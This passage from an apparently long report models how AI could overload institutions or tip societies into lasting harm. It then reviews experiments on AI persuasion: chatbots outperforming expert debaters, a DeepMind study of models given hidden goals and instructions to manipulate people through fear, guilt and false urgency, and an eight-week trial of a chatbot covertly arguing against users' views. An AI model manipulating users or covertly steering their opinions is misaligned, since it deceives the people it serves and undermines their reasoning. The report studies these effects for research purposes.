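Courts, public agencies, content moderators and banks' fraud teams all handle cases that other people send them. In the simplest model from queueing theory, cases arrive at random and one office handles them in turn, with some taking longer than others. If the office can handle μ cases a day and λ arrive, a case takes an average of 1/(μ − λ) days from arrival to completion.

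If an office can handle 100 cases a day and 50 arrive, a case takes about half an hour on average. With 90 arrivals a day it takes 2.4 hours, and with 99 it takes 24 hours. The increase from 50 to 90 adds about two hours, while the next nine arrivals add more than 21. At 100 or more arrivals a day, there is no stable average. With 110, the backlog grows by about ten cases a day for as long as the flow continues.

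AI can push an office towards this limit by making submissions easier to write, or, even if their number stays the same, by making them longer and more plausible, so that each takes more time to assess. If each takes 10% longer, capacity falls from 100 to about 91 a day. With 90 arrivals a day, the average time then rises from 0.1 days to 1.1 days.

This kind of congestion is reversible. After 30 days at 110 arrivals a day, the office has a backlog of about 300 cases. If arrivals then fall to 90, it clears about ten cases a day and catches up in another month. Recovery is slow, but it starts as soon as arrivals drop below the level at which the backlog began to grow.

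Recovery is harder if people who are waiting create more work. Suppose 80 new cases arrive each day, and every case in the backlog generates 0.05 enquiries a day, each taking as long as a new case. A backlog of 400 would then produce 20 enquiries a day, bringing the total to the office's capacity of 100. The backlog would shrink if it were below 400 and grow if it were above. A week-long flood of AI-written submissions could push it past 400 and leave the office overloaded after the flood had ended.

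To test the model, an agency would need daily counts of arrivals, completed cases and open cases. A rise in submissions alone is weak evidence of danger, because an office running at half its capacity can absorb a large increase. Repeat enquiries are worth counting separately because they determine whether the office can recover by itself. Public records of overloaded institutions rarely report these quantities separately.

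Defenders can raise the limit by hiring people or by using AI themselves, but AI may help less than it seems to. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) models the use of language models in security operations centres, the teams that investigate possible attacks on an organisation's computers. It counts the time staff spend checking the AI's answers and redoing the wrong ones, and finds that using the models is unprofitable in most configurations at current prices. If a case takes five minutes by hand, checking the AI's answer takes four, and one answer in five is wrong and needs redoing, the average is still five minutes. Capacity rises substantially only when staff can trust most answers without checking them.

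The office could also filter submissions. Suppose 50 genuine and 100 AI-generated submissions arrive each day, and a filter removes 60% of the AI-generated ones and 5% of the genuine ones. About 88 remain, which the office can handle without delay. But each day the filter also denies a hearing to two or three people whose submissions were genuine.

### Feedback and hysteresis

The repeat enquiries are an example of self-reinforcing feedback. The ecologist Marten Scheffer and his colleagues have used a simple type of equation to describe what such feedback can do, for instance when a clear lake suddenly turns murky as nutrients wash into it. One version is

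dx/dt = a − x + x⁸/(1 + x⁸).

Here x could be the damage to public trust, and a could be outside pressure, such as the flow of fake content. The term −x is repair, which grows in proportion to the damage. The last term is the further damage that existing damage causes. It stays close to zero while x is well below 1 and then rises steeply towards its maximum of 1. The units are arbitrary, and nobody has fitted this equation to harm from AI.

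If the pressure, a, rises slowly from zero, the damage, x, at first rises slowly with it. At a = 0.6, the damage settles at about 0.62. Just above a = 0.66, repair can no longer offset the feedback, and a very small increase in pressure more than doubles the damage, to about 1.64.

If the pressure returns to 0.6, the damage stays at about 1.57 because it now sustains itself. It drops to the lower level only when the pressure a falls below about 0.39. Because of this hysteresis, a society that tipped at 0.66 has to reduce the pressure by about 40% to recover. Between 0.39 and 0.66, a society can be in either state at the same pressure, depending on its history.

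A sudden shock can also tip the system early. At a = 0.5, damage rests at 0.50, and a shock has to push it past 1 before the feedback takes over. At a = 0.6, damage rests at 0.62, and a shock only has to push it past 0.90. The steady pressure has raised the resting level by only 0.12, but it has nearly halved the shock needed, from 0.50 to 0.28. This is one way to make Kasirzadeh's accumulative route precise. Monitoring only the level of damage could therefore be falsely reassuring.

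Feedback alone isn't enough to produce a jump. If the exponent in the equation is 2 instead of 8, damage still causes more damage, but x rises smoothly as pressure increases. A tipping point requires a range in which an extra unit of damage causes new damage faster than the society can repair it. A diagram of arrows linking fraud, distrust and unemployment in a circle identifies a possible loop, but doesn't show whether the loop is strong enough to produce a jump.

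Defenders can change the result by changing the speed of repair. In the table, −bx replaces −x in the equation, and b = 1 is the original case.

| Speed of repair, b | Pressure at which damage jumps | Pressure at which it falls back |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.39 |
| 1.5 | 1.06 | 0.97 |
| above about 2.03 | no jump | no jump |

Faster repair raises the threshold, makes recovery easier and can eventually remove the tipping point. Slower repair does the opposite. If b falls below about 0.69, damage that has jumped stays high even when the pressure drops to zero, so reversing it requires some other intervention. The dispute over whether institutions will learn or become exhausted therefore also concerns where the threshold lies and whether one exists.

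A sudden rise in harm isn't good evidence for this model, because the pressure might also have risen suddenly. Better evidence would come from cases where the pressure fell, for example after police shut down a large network of fake accounts. If the harm fell back to its old level along the same path it rose, there was no hysteresis. Researchers could also compare similar institutions under similar pressure, since the model predicts that some would cope well and others badly, with few in between. Statistical warning signs might also help, but only if a threshold of this kind exists.

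### Which harms feed themselves

Most growing harms may not have the required feedback. Fraud has one obvious feedback loop, in which criminals reinvest their profits in more fraud. This can produce rapid growth, but it also uses up victims, and as people hear about scams, they stop answering unknown callers and become harder to reach.

Another feedback loop involves law enforcement. If the number of crimes grows while the number of investigators stays the same, each criminal's chance of arrest falls and crime becomes more attractive. The loop would hardly affect romance-baiting, because the chance of arrest is already so low. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 0.05% of perpetrators are ever caught. The loop might be stronger for crimes that police now solve fairly often.

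Public comments and complaints are better candidates. Groups compete for an agency's attention, as in the congestion game, and people who hear nothing back write again. An agency could test both links with its own records. But it could easily break the loop, for example by merging duplicate messages or telling people where they are in the queue.

Damage to shared knowledge is the hardest case to judge. Fake content could make people less willing to pay for reliable news. Publishers would then have less money for checking facts, and fakes would be harder to expose. Each step is plausible, but the loop would cause a sudden change in a society only if the steps were strong enough in combination. Opinion can also shift suddenly in models where a small, committed minority changes what a whole group accepts, but those models depend on how people copy one another, not on damage to institutions.

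A harm without strong feedback can still cross a threshold by becoming profitable or by exceeding an institution's capacity. These changes are easier to reverse, because raising the cost of causing the harm or hiring more staff can undo them. Evidence that a harm has become profitable is therefore not enough to show that society is close to a tipping point.

### If attackers and defenders both scale up

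In most of the models so far, pressure rises first and defenders respond afterwards. But AI may strengthen attackers and defenders at once, and the outcome then doesn't depend only on which side gains more. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) examine what happens when both sides increase their efforts in proportion. They find that in several kinds of conflict, this growth helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

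Their clearest example is the search for flaws in software. An attacker wants flaws that the defender hasn't found, and a defender wants to find them first and fix them. Suppose a program contains N flaws, and that each side finds them at random and independently. If the attacker finds A and the defender finds D, the attacker can expect to have A × (N − D)/N usable flaws. With 100 flaws in the program and equal effort on both sides, the result is:

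- 9 usable flaws if each side finds 10
- 25 if each side finds 50
- 9 if each side finds 90
- none if each side finds all 100.

At first the two sides find mostly different flaws, so more searching gives the attacker more to use. Later the defender has found nearly all of them, and the attacker mostly finds flaws that can no longer be exploited. Anyone who observed only the first half of this process would see harm rising steadily and might expect it to continue. Harm might also never start to fall. Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that no new flaws appear in the meantime, and note that in practice defenders would have to find flaws faster than programmers introduce them. But if both sides use similar tools and therefore find the same flaws, the defender benefits.

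They list four conditions that together are enough to produce this pattern. A fully defended point must be nearly impossible to attack successfully. Defenders must be able, with enough effort, to cover every point. Attackers must be able to find gaps until defenders reach that level of effort. And the attack as a whole must succeed if it succeeds at any point, and fail otherwise. Missile defence probably doesn't meet the second condition. Interceptors sometimes miss and can get in one another's way, so more missiles get through in a larger exchange.

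Garfinkel and Dafoe leave phishing and other deception to future work, and it isn't obvious that growing investment eventually favours defenders there too. Fixing a flaw in a program removes it, but a person who has learned to recognise one scam can still fall for another, and AI makes it easy to invent new stories. Defenders can never cover every possible story. But nearly all these scams end in a payment, and there are far fewer ways to move money than there are stories to tell. A bank that delays every large transfer to a new recipient protects against many scams at once, including ones nobody has thought of yet. If growing investment does eventually favour defenders against fraud, it will probably do so at the point of payment, and many honest transfers will be slower as a result.

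## Laboratory experiments on AI persuasion and manipulation

AI has made scam conversations cheaper, and researchers have run experiments with volunteers to test whether it also makes them more likely to succeed. These experiments measure efficacy, which is how much a message or conversation changes the beliefs or actions of the people exposed to it. They don't measure exposure, which is whether people encounter the message at all, because researchers guarantee it by paying people to take part. Defrauding volunteers would be unethical, so most of the experiments use political opinions, small donations or fictional investments.

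### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The largest set of experiments, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 language models on 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model instructed to argue for one side, and then rated the statement again. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. In a typical condition, they moved opinion by about 9 points compared with a control group. Chatting with GPT-4o had 41% more effect than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a GPT-4o conversation remained.

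Model size and personalisation had only modest effects on persuasion, though many people had worried that larger models would become far more persuasive, or that models would use personal data to find each person's weak spot. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points. Personalisation added 0.4 points on average and never more than one point, even when the model knew the participant's age, politics and reasons for holding the original view.

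Post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves, made more difference. Two versions of GPT-4o, similar in size but released about seven months apart, differed by 3.5 points, slightly more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. They also built a reward model, a second AI system that picked, from a dozen or more possible replies, the one most likely to change the participant's mind. This added 2.3 points to the persuasiveness of open models, which anyone can download and modify. A propagandist doesn't need the largest model, because the reward model raised the effect of one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o.

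The models' instructions also affected how persuasive they were. Models shifted opinion by 8.3 points when told only to be as persuasive as possible, and by 10.6 points when told to supply facts and evidence. Models told to draw out the person's views first, or to appeal to the person's moral values, were less persuasive than those given the basic instruction.

Persuasiveness tracked information density, the number of checkable claims in a conversation, more closely than any other factor. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. Information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all conditions, and 75% among models with their developers' own post-training. The researchers assigned the instructions at random, so they can be confident that asking for facts made models more persuasive, but less confident that the facts themselves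 were the cause, because the instruction may also have changed the length or tone of the replies.

The gains in persuasion came with a loss of accuracy. An automated checker, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of all claims as accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, it rated 62% of claims as accurate when the model was instructed to supply facts and 78% under other instructions. The researchers also examined the 500 conversations they predicted would be most persuasive, given the model, training and instructions. These shifted opinion by 15.9 points and contained 22 claims on average, nearly 30% of them inaccurate, compared with about six claims, 16% of them inaccurate, across all conditions.

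False claims don't seem to have been more persuasive than true ones. When the researchers told one large model to make up information, its accuracy fell slightly but its persuasiveness didn't rise. Errors seem to be a by-product of making many claims, perhaps because models run out of accurate ones.

These experiments are also the best available check for a jump in persuasive ability. Hackenburg and colleagues compared a straight line with a flexible curve that could have shown a bend or a sudden rise. The curve predicted the results no better than the line, although the models ranged over more than four orders of magnitude in computing power. Because the axis for computing power is logarithmic, a straight line means that returns diminish, with each further gain of 1.6 points requiring ten times as much computing power. The check is incomplete because the trend among models with their developers'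 own post-training was too uncertain to show whether size helped at all, and the newest models dated from the first half of 2025.

### How AI beat expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared later models with much stronger human persuaders, analysing 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Participants did not know whether they were chatting with a person or one of several leading models. In the experiments on opinions, they discussed one of ten UK policies for a median of 14 minutes. The models were instructed to supply information, the strategy that had worked best in 2025.

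| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers chosen at random | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Online workers who did best in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had good reason to try hard. They chose the policies and were paid for about eight hours of research, and the most persuasive won £1,000. The best individual in the first two experiments, a coached debater, reached an estimated 9.9 points, compared with the AI average of 13.9.

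During the coaching, debaters practised against the AI and reread their old conversations, each marked with how much it had changed the other person's view. They could also see what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, too little to rule out chance.

The AI's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers limited it to replies of similar length and speed. The debaters had written about 54 words per reply and taken about 95 seconds over each, while the AI had written 294 words in less than a second. With the AI restricted to about 55 words and 92 seconds, the estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of about 1.6 either way.

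So the amount the AI wrote explains its apparent advantage in quality. The unrestricted AI wrote roughly 1,900 words per conversation and a coached debater roughly 280, based on multiplying words per reply by the number of replies. Participants' ratings fit this explanation. When the AI was slow and brief, their ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points, while their ratings of how well they felt understood fell by only about 7.

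*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) tested whether persuaders work out what the other party doesn't know. OpenAI's o3 model did badly at persuading a "rational bot", a program that responded only to the specific information it lacked and could penalise irrelevant facts. Human persuaders could win the bot over. But with real people, who held their own values, o3 succeeded 66% of the time and human persuaders 45%. It did so by giving people a large amount of information, including facts they didn't need. A model can evidently persuade people more often than humans do without being better at understanding them.

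The number of claims is probably not the whole explanation. The slowed-down AI still made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, while the coached debaters made between four and five, up 54% from about three. If only the count mattered, the AI should have stayed well ahead. Each of the debaters' claims was apparently more persuasive, perhaps because they chose better ones. The restriction also changed both the length and the speed of replies, so it is unclear which mattered more.

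The rules of the experiment may also have widened the gap. The researchers disabled pasting to keep out AI-written text, and human persuaders couldn't type while they waited for an answer. Real campaigners can paste in prepared paragraphs, which might narrow the gap but probably wouldn't close it, since someone still has to find the right paragraph for each reply.

In terms of the five tests for a change in kind, writing speed was a scarce input that AI makes abundant. A messaging service could partly restore the limit on speed by capping the length of messages or delaying them. That would remove AI's lead within a conversation but not limit how many conversations an operator could hold at once. At £30 an hour, 14 minutes of an elite debater's time costs £7 before bonuses, while the simulated scam conversations in Squire's test cost about 1.5 cents each. Even a slowed-down AI would give a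 small group the equivalent of thousands of champion debaters, which no campaign could hire at any price.

### From opinions to donations

Hackenburg and colleagues also compared AI with human canvassers at fundraising, because getting people to give money is harder than getting them to change a rating on a screen. The 18 canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. Participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to the charity. The AI raised 21.3p more per person than a neutral chat did, and the canvassers raised 6.6p more.

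That is more than three times as much, but the ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p. The AI's lead of 14.7p is much more certain. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) objects that decisions about fractions of a pound may not generalise to real donations. People who have just received a bonus for answering questions may treat it as spare change, and canvassers usually seek larger or regular gifts.

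Quantity of information is also a less secure explanation for the money the AI raised, and something else may have helped. The researchers didn't test a slowed-down AI in the fundraising contest, and they told the AI to describe what a donation would achieve, not to supply as many facts as possible. In earlier work, some of them had found that information-dense conversations were less effective at getting people to take political action.

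In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again. Among those who answered the questions about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's effect on a new decision about donating had also disappeared.

How much this fading matters depends on the harm. A propagandist who wants to change a country's opinions would have to keep persuading the same people. A fraudster needs the effect to last only until the victim sends the money, and someone campaigning the day before an election needs it to last only until the next day.

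### How often a model manipulates, and whether it works

Persuasion with facts is not necessarily harmful. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) defines manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. The Google DeepMind team measured how often a model uses manipulative techniques (propensity) separately from how much people's beliefs and actions change, whichever techniques the model used (efficacy).

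Researchers ran nine studies with 10,101 people, covering public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India. In the finance studies, participants divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, discussed the choice with Gemini 3 Pro, and then divided it again. They could also stake a small bonus on their choice.

Every participant received a one-sided case in one of three forms. Some read it on cards, without any AI. Others talked to a model with a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative techniques ("explicit steering"). The rest talked to a model with the same kind of hidden goal but instructions not to deceive or invent information ("non-explicit steering").

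To measure propensity, another AI model searched the policy conversations for eight techniques:

- appeals to fear
- appeals to guilt
- blaming or denigrating an out-group
- making people doubt their surroundings, such as the news or other people
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity.

At least one form of manipulation appeared in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering, where the model had a hidden goal but no instructions to manipulate. The 8.8% is not an estimate for ordinary use, because most people's chatbots have no hidden goal. In simulated conversations, which produced higher rates overall, the figure was 22.3% when the model had a hidden goal and 1.9% when it was instructed to help the person decide.

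Akbulut and colleagues report efficacy as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who didn't. Among people who initially disagreed with the policy case they received, 174 of the 553 who read cards changed sides, giving odds of 174/379, or 0.46. Of the 508 who talked to the AI under non-explicit steering, 232 changed sides, giving odds of 232/276, or 0.84. The odds ratio is 0.84/0.46, or about 1.83. A ratio of 1 would mean that the odds of changing sides were the same after talking to the AI as after reading the cards.

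| Domain and outcome | Explicit steering (95% interval) | Non-explicit steering (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 2.10 (1.64–2.69) | 1.83 (1.43–2.35) |
| Policy: gave money | 1.25 (0.99–1.58) | 1.25 (0.98–1.58) |
| Finance: changed preferred fund | 3.44 (2.63–4.51) | 3.05 (2.33–3.98) |
| Finance: staked bonus | 1.52 (1.28–1.81) | 1.38 (1.16–1.63) |
| Health: changed preferred supplement | 1.42 (1.11–1.82) | 0.79 (0.62–1.02) |
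| Health: gave up bonus for a trial | 1.16 (0.87–1.53) | 1.02 (0.77–1.36) |

On policy topics, explicitly steering the model towards manipulation more than tripled the rate of manipulative replies, but the share of people who changed sides rose only from about 46% to 49%, which could easily be chance. This is the main evidence that how often a model manipulates doesn't predict how well the manipulation works.

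One likely reason is that some techniques backfire. People were less likely to move towards the model's view when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it cast doubt on their surroundings or blamed an out-group. If techniques have opposite effects, a count of all of them together will predict very little. But these are correlations, and the cause could run the other way, since a model might appeal to fear because the person is already resisting. The researchers also didn't correct for the number of comparisons, so some of the correlations may be due to chance.

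Another reason may be that ordinary argument produced most of the persuasion in both conditions. Someone persuaded by a reply that contained an appeal to fear and three relevant facts may have responded to the facts. That would fit the results on information density, although Akbulut and colleagues didn't test it.

Errors in counting manipulative techniques could also hide a real connection. The AI judge was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% of the time on difficult ones, and human experts and lay raters often disagreed about such cases too. In finance, explicit steering was better at strengthening a preference people already had, and in health it was better at changing people's minds, so manipulative instructions do sometimes increase a model's influence. It is unknown whether they did so by producing more manipulation, because the team counted techniques only in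 the policy studies and the instructions may also have made the model's replies livelier. Participants found the health conversations repetitive, especially under non-explicit steering.

The differences between domains are similarly hard to interpret. The health cards, which presented their case as reviews from a focus group, changed more minds than the policy or finance cards. A low odds ratio for health may therefore be due as much to the strength of the cards as to any weakness in the model. Results also differed between countries, particularly between India and the other two.

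Preventing harm requires considering both a model's propensity to manipulate and its efficacy. A model that often manipulates may have little effect on people, though it still treats them badly. Software that scans for threats and guilt-tripping would miss a model that was highly effective but rarely used any of the eight techniques. Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments were also poor at spotting falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation with whether participants felt the persuader had lied.

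### Whether passing human experts is a threshold

In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that AI would reach "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence" (quoted in Tadepalli (2026), *Where is all the AI persuasion?*). In timed text conversations with strangers, AI has now been more persuasive than every group of human experts that researchers have tested. This could serve as a capability threshold, but it is much less clear that crossing it has any effect on society.

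How far a conversation moves someone's opinion matters to them whether or not an expert would have moved it less. The 2025 experiments found no sudden change in this effect as models grew. If a campaign replaced elite debaters with AI and held the same number of conversations, the effect per conversation would rise from 8.3 points to 12.9, increasing the total effect on opinion by about 55%. If it also held a hundred times as many conversations, the total would be about 155 times as large, with nearly all of the increase coming from the number of conversations.

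By this reasoning, a more important threshold came earlier, when AI became about as persuasive as an ordinary person and far cheaper. According to Linch, a 2025 meta-analysis of seven studies found no significant difference between AI and human persuaders. Few scam syndicates or propaganda offices have employed champion debaters, so researchers estimating AI's marginal risk should compare it with the scripts, advertisements and poorly paid workers that such groups already use.

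A persuader's skill could matter more when people make a yes-or-no decision, because a modest lead in average opinion can become a large lead in decisions if many people are close to the dividing line. Among participants who at first opposed the policy they discussed, 48% ended up supporting it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group of persuaders. Skill might also matter in a contest where only one side has AI. If both sides have it, their effects may partly cancel out, but none of these experiments had two AI persuaders talk to the same person.

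Linch doubts that AI has reached expert level at persuasion in any broad sense. If persuasion includes building relationships, holding the public's attention and shaping what people think others believe, Linch's best guess is that AI falls between an ordinary person and an ordinary professional. Linch gives more weight to how little influence AI seems to have had in the world than to the experiments. This weighting is reasonable for judging professional persuasion as a whole, but low visible influence is weak evidence about ability, because campaigns may not have used the best models well and some try to stay hidden. Ethics rules also stop researchers from testing the lies and threats that criminals would use freely.

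The experiments favour persuasion in other ways too. Participants had agreed to take part and were paid. They discussed assigned topics, many of which they probably had no strong feelings about, and AI's lead was somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) cautions that behaviour in its studies does not necessarily predict behaviour outside them. It also mentions that Google DeepMind now has a capability level for manipulation.

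Attention is probably the largest difference. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. If a campaign got 1% of voters to spend 14 minutes with its chatbot, and each shifted by 12.9 points, average opinion among all voters would move by 0.13 points, falling to about 0.02 points after the effect had faded. Simon cites an estimate that, including the cost of reaching people, AI persuades a voter for $48 to $75, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. That saving is useful, but far smaller than the difference in cost between a debater's time and an AI conversation.

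Companies that run popular chatbots have less trouble getting people's attention, because hundreds of millions of people already start conversations with chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a developer could influence public contests by deciding which positions its models will argue for, even if everyone had equal access to them. A slight, steady slant might be enough, without the models having to beat a champion debater, if its effects built up faster than they faded. The experiments measured the effect of a single conversation and then its decay, so they don't show whether the effects of many conversations would add up.

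## Experiments on persuasion and scams in ordinary conditions

A company that runs a popular chatbot already has its users' attention, so it could try to shift their opinions gradually, without paying them to sit through an argument. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested whether this would work.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

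The researchers built a working chatbot service, with web search, voice and a phone app, and emailed invitations to nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. The 3,160 people in the experiment used it for four weeks so that they would get used to it and come to trust it. The researchers then divided them at random into three groups for another eight weeks:

- 1,422 people used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone
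- 1,106 people used the same chatbot without those instructions
- 632 people also used the unmodified chatbot, and at the end had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and it fits easily into conversations about jobs, money or automation. They gave the chatbot hidden instructions to raise it at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it came up naturally. Participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, and could talk about whatever they liked.

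| Outcome | Eight weeks of covert argument (95% interval) | One open conversation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Shift in opinion, on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary, so a shift of 0.034 standard deviations is tiny. The single open conversation had about ten times the effect. The covert effect was barely distinguishable from zero in a test that looked only for movement in the predicted direction. Seven weekly surveys detected no effect in any week and no clear sign of growth. The laboratory studies couldn't show whether the effects of many conversations would add up. In this experiment they didn't visibly add up, although each person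 received very little persuasion.

### Why so little of the argument got through

In the covert group, 40% of people never had a conversation in which the chatbot mentioned basic income, and the figure would have been higher if the researchers hadn't intervened. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered the topic, so the researchers added an economics story to the service's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on its home page. They did this for all three groups to keep the comparison fair. Even so, the chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations.

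Most political topics would have given it fewer opportunities. Everyday questions about money and work made up 4.5% of conversations on the service, and economic problems 1.8%. The war in Iran accounted for 0.7%, immigration for 0.3% and abortion for 0.04%.

But lack of exposure explains only part of the gap between covert and open persuasion. The hidden instructions raised the share of people who heard the chatbot argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average covert effect, 0.034, by 0.51 gives an estimated effect of about 0.07 on the people the argument reached. The open conversation moved people five times as much. If exposure had been the only obstacle, the average covert effect would have been about half the open one, or 0.18.

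The brevity of the covert arguments probably explains the rest of the gap. Sentences that named basic income totaled a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 per open one. This fits the laboratory finding that chatbots persuade largely by giving people a lot of information. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings for covert arguments received more than twice as many as those whose conversations had offered the fewest, but their opinions didn't shift more. The average effect was so small, though, that the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference between the two groups.

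The effect may also have faded quickly. The shift was 0.10 standard deviations among people who had a suitable conversation in the day before the final survey and 0.06 among those who had one in the week before. Which group people fell into depended on what they chose to talk about, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The covert approach did work when people were discussing the topic. During the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with chatbots, some of which had a similar instruction to present it favourably. Opinion shifted by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later. A model can therefore be well past a capability threshold for persuasion and still hardly affect what its users think, because they mostly ask it about other things.

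### Could a determined company do better?

The experiment covered only one issue, and Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on most others because people hold firmer views on polarised issues. This reasoning is convincing for abortion, but less so for a local election in which voters know nothing about the candidates and might ask a chatbot directly. A company could also slant its chatbot's answers on many issues at once. This would give it more opportunities to influence users, but outsiders who regularly put the same questions to the chatbot would have more chances to notice.

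The payments and the suggested topics probably made persuasion easier than it would be in ordinary use, but other features of the experiment may have made it harder. Participants had used the service for only four weeks when the covert arguments began, and people may give more weight to a chatbot they have relied on for years. The consent form had also warned participants that they might encounter persuasive information.

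Even a tiny effect could decide a close referendum if it reached millions of people. If 30% of voters use a chatbot that raises support for a proposal by one percentage point among its users, support among all voters rises by 0.3 points and the gap between the two sides changes by 0.6 points. Velez and colleagues accept that effects of this size could matter in a close election. But their one-point estimate is very uncertain, and the true effect on votes could be zero or more than three times as large.

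A company might also try harder to persuade users than the researchers did. Their hidden instructions were deliberately restrained, and they didn't give the models extra training in persuasion, though such training had made a large difference in the laboratory. They reply that users would notice. Even the restrained chatbot struck people as slightly more biased, and they were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they didn't use it measurably less during the experiment. People found the open conversation far more obviously persuasive. When the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments in May 2025, the episode quickly became news.

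Fear of losing customers restrains a company with competitors. It would matter less to a government that controls the only permitted chatbot, or to an owner who cares more about influence than profit. The experiment also does not show how people would respond to a chatbot that argued forcefully in everyday use, because the open conversation took place inside a survey.

### What it costs to reach and persuade a voter

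A campaign without a popular chatbot of its own has to pay for attention. The estimate Simon cites of the cost of persuading a voter comes from *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025). The paper divides persuasion into two steps: a voter has to receive a message (exposure) and then accept it (efficacy).

Two survey experiments with more than 10,000 people measured persuasive efficacy. In one, participants either chatted with an AI model or watched a three-minute video of a teacher, both arguing that undocumented immigrants should pay the lower college fees that state residents pay. Each raised support by about 13 percentage points, of which about five remained a month later. In the other, a newer model was no more persuasive than real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds on three issues. Because efficacy was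 so similar, the cost comparison depends on exposure and on how well each effect holds up outside a survey.

The cost per persuaded voter is the cost of reaching one person divided by the chance of persuading that person. Chen and colleagues priced unskippable YouTube advertisements at $50 per thousand views, or 5 cents a view. They assumed that an advertisement keeps only 1% of its lasting five-point effect when people watch it at home, where they pay less attention than survey participants do. That leaves an effect of 0.05 percentage points, or one persuaded voter for every 2,000 views, at a cost of $100.

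For the chatbot, they assumed that the whole five-point effect would carry over, which means one persuaded voter for every 20 conversations. They then tried three ways of finding people to talk to the chatbot.

| Recruitment | Conversations and spending | Cost per conversation, including the model | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisement on Meta's platforms | 55 for $199.74 | $3.68 | $74 |
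| The same, with a $1 reward | 102 for $264.35 | $2.64 | $53 |
| Paid survey website | Standard rates | $2.39 | $48 |

The 2026 journal version gives a range of $48 to $75 and reaches the same conclusion, according to *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026).

The comparison with advertising is much less reliable than it appears, because it discounts the advertisement's effect by 99% and doesn't discount the chatbot's. Chen and colleagues had asked 12 experts how much of an advertisement's effect would survive outside a survey. The median answer was 14%, and the lowest, which the comparison uses, was 1%. At 14%, persuading a voter through advertising would cost about $7. Chatbots would also lose some of their effect outside a survey. The first two rows of the table count anyone who typed even one message, whereas the median participant in the experiments typed four. Counting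 only people who typed at least two would raise the $53 to about $73. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose the low figure for advertising and acknowledge that they may be overstating the chatbot's effect. The study therefore doesn't establish that chatbots are a cheaper way to win votes than advertising.

The campaign without a reward spent $3.68 on each conversation. About 5 cents of that went on running the model, and nearly all the rest went on getting someone to start talking. A free model would have saved the campaign little more than 1%. Cheaper AI makes political content easier to produce, but it doesn't increase the attention people have for it.

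Chen and colleagues saw no large threat in 2025, mainly because they doubted that anyone could recruit enough people. The survey website had about 110,000 active users in the US, so talking to all of them would win about 5,500 votes. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement with the reward on Meta, fewer than 1% typed two or more messages. They estimate that showing it to 130 million adults would win 57,000 votes, compared with 21,000 for a month of YouTube advertising. The argument about scale therefore also depends on the discounts. At 14%, the YouTube campaign would win about 294,000 votes.

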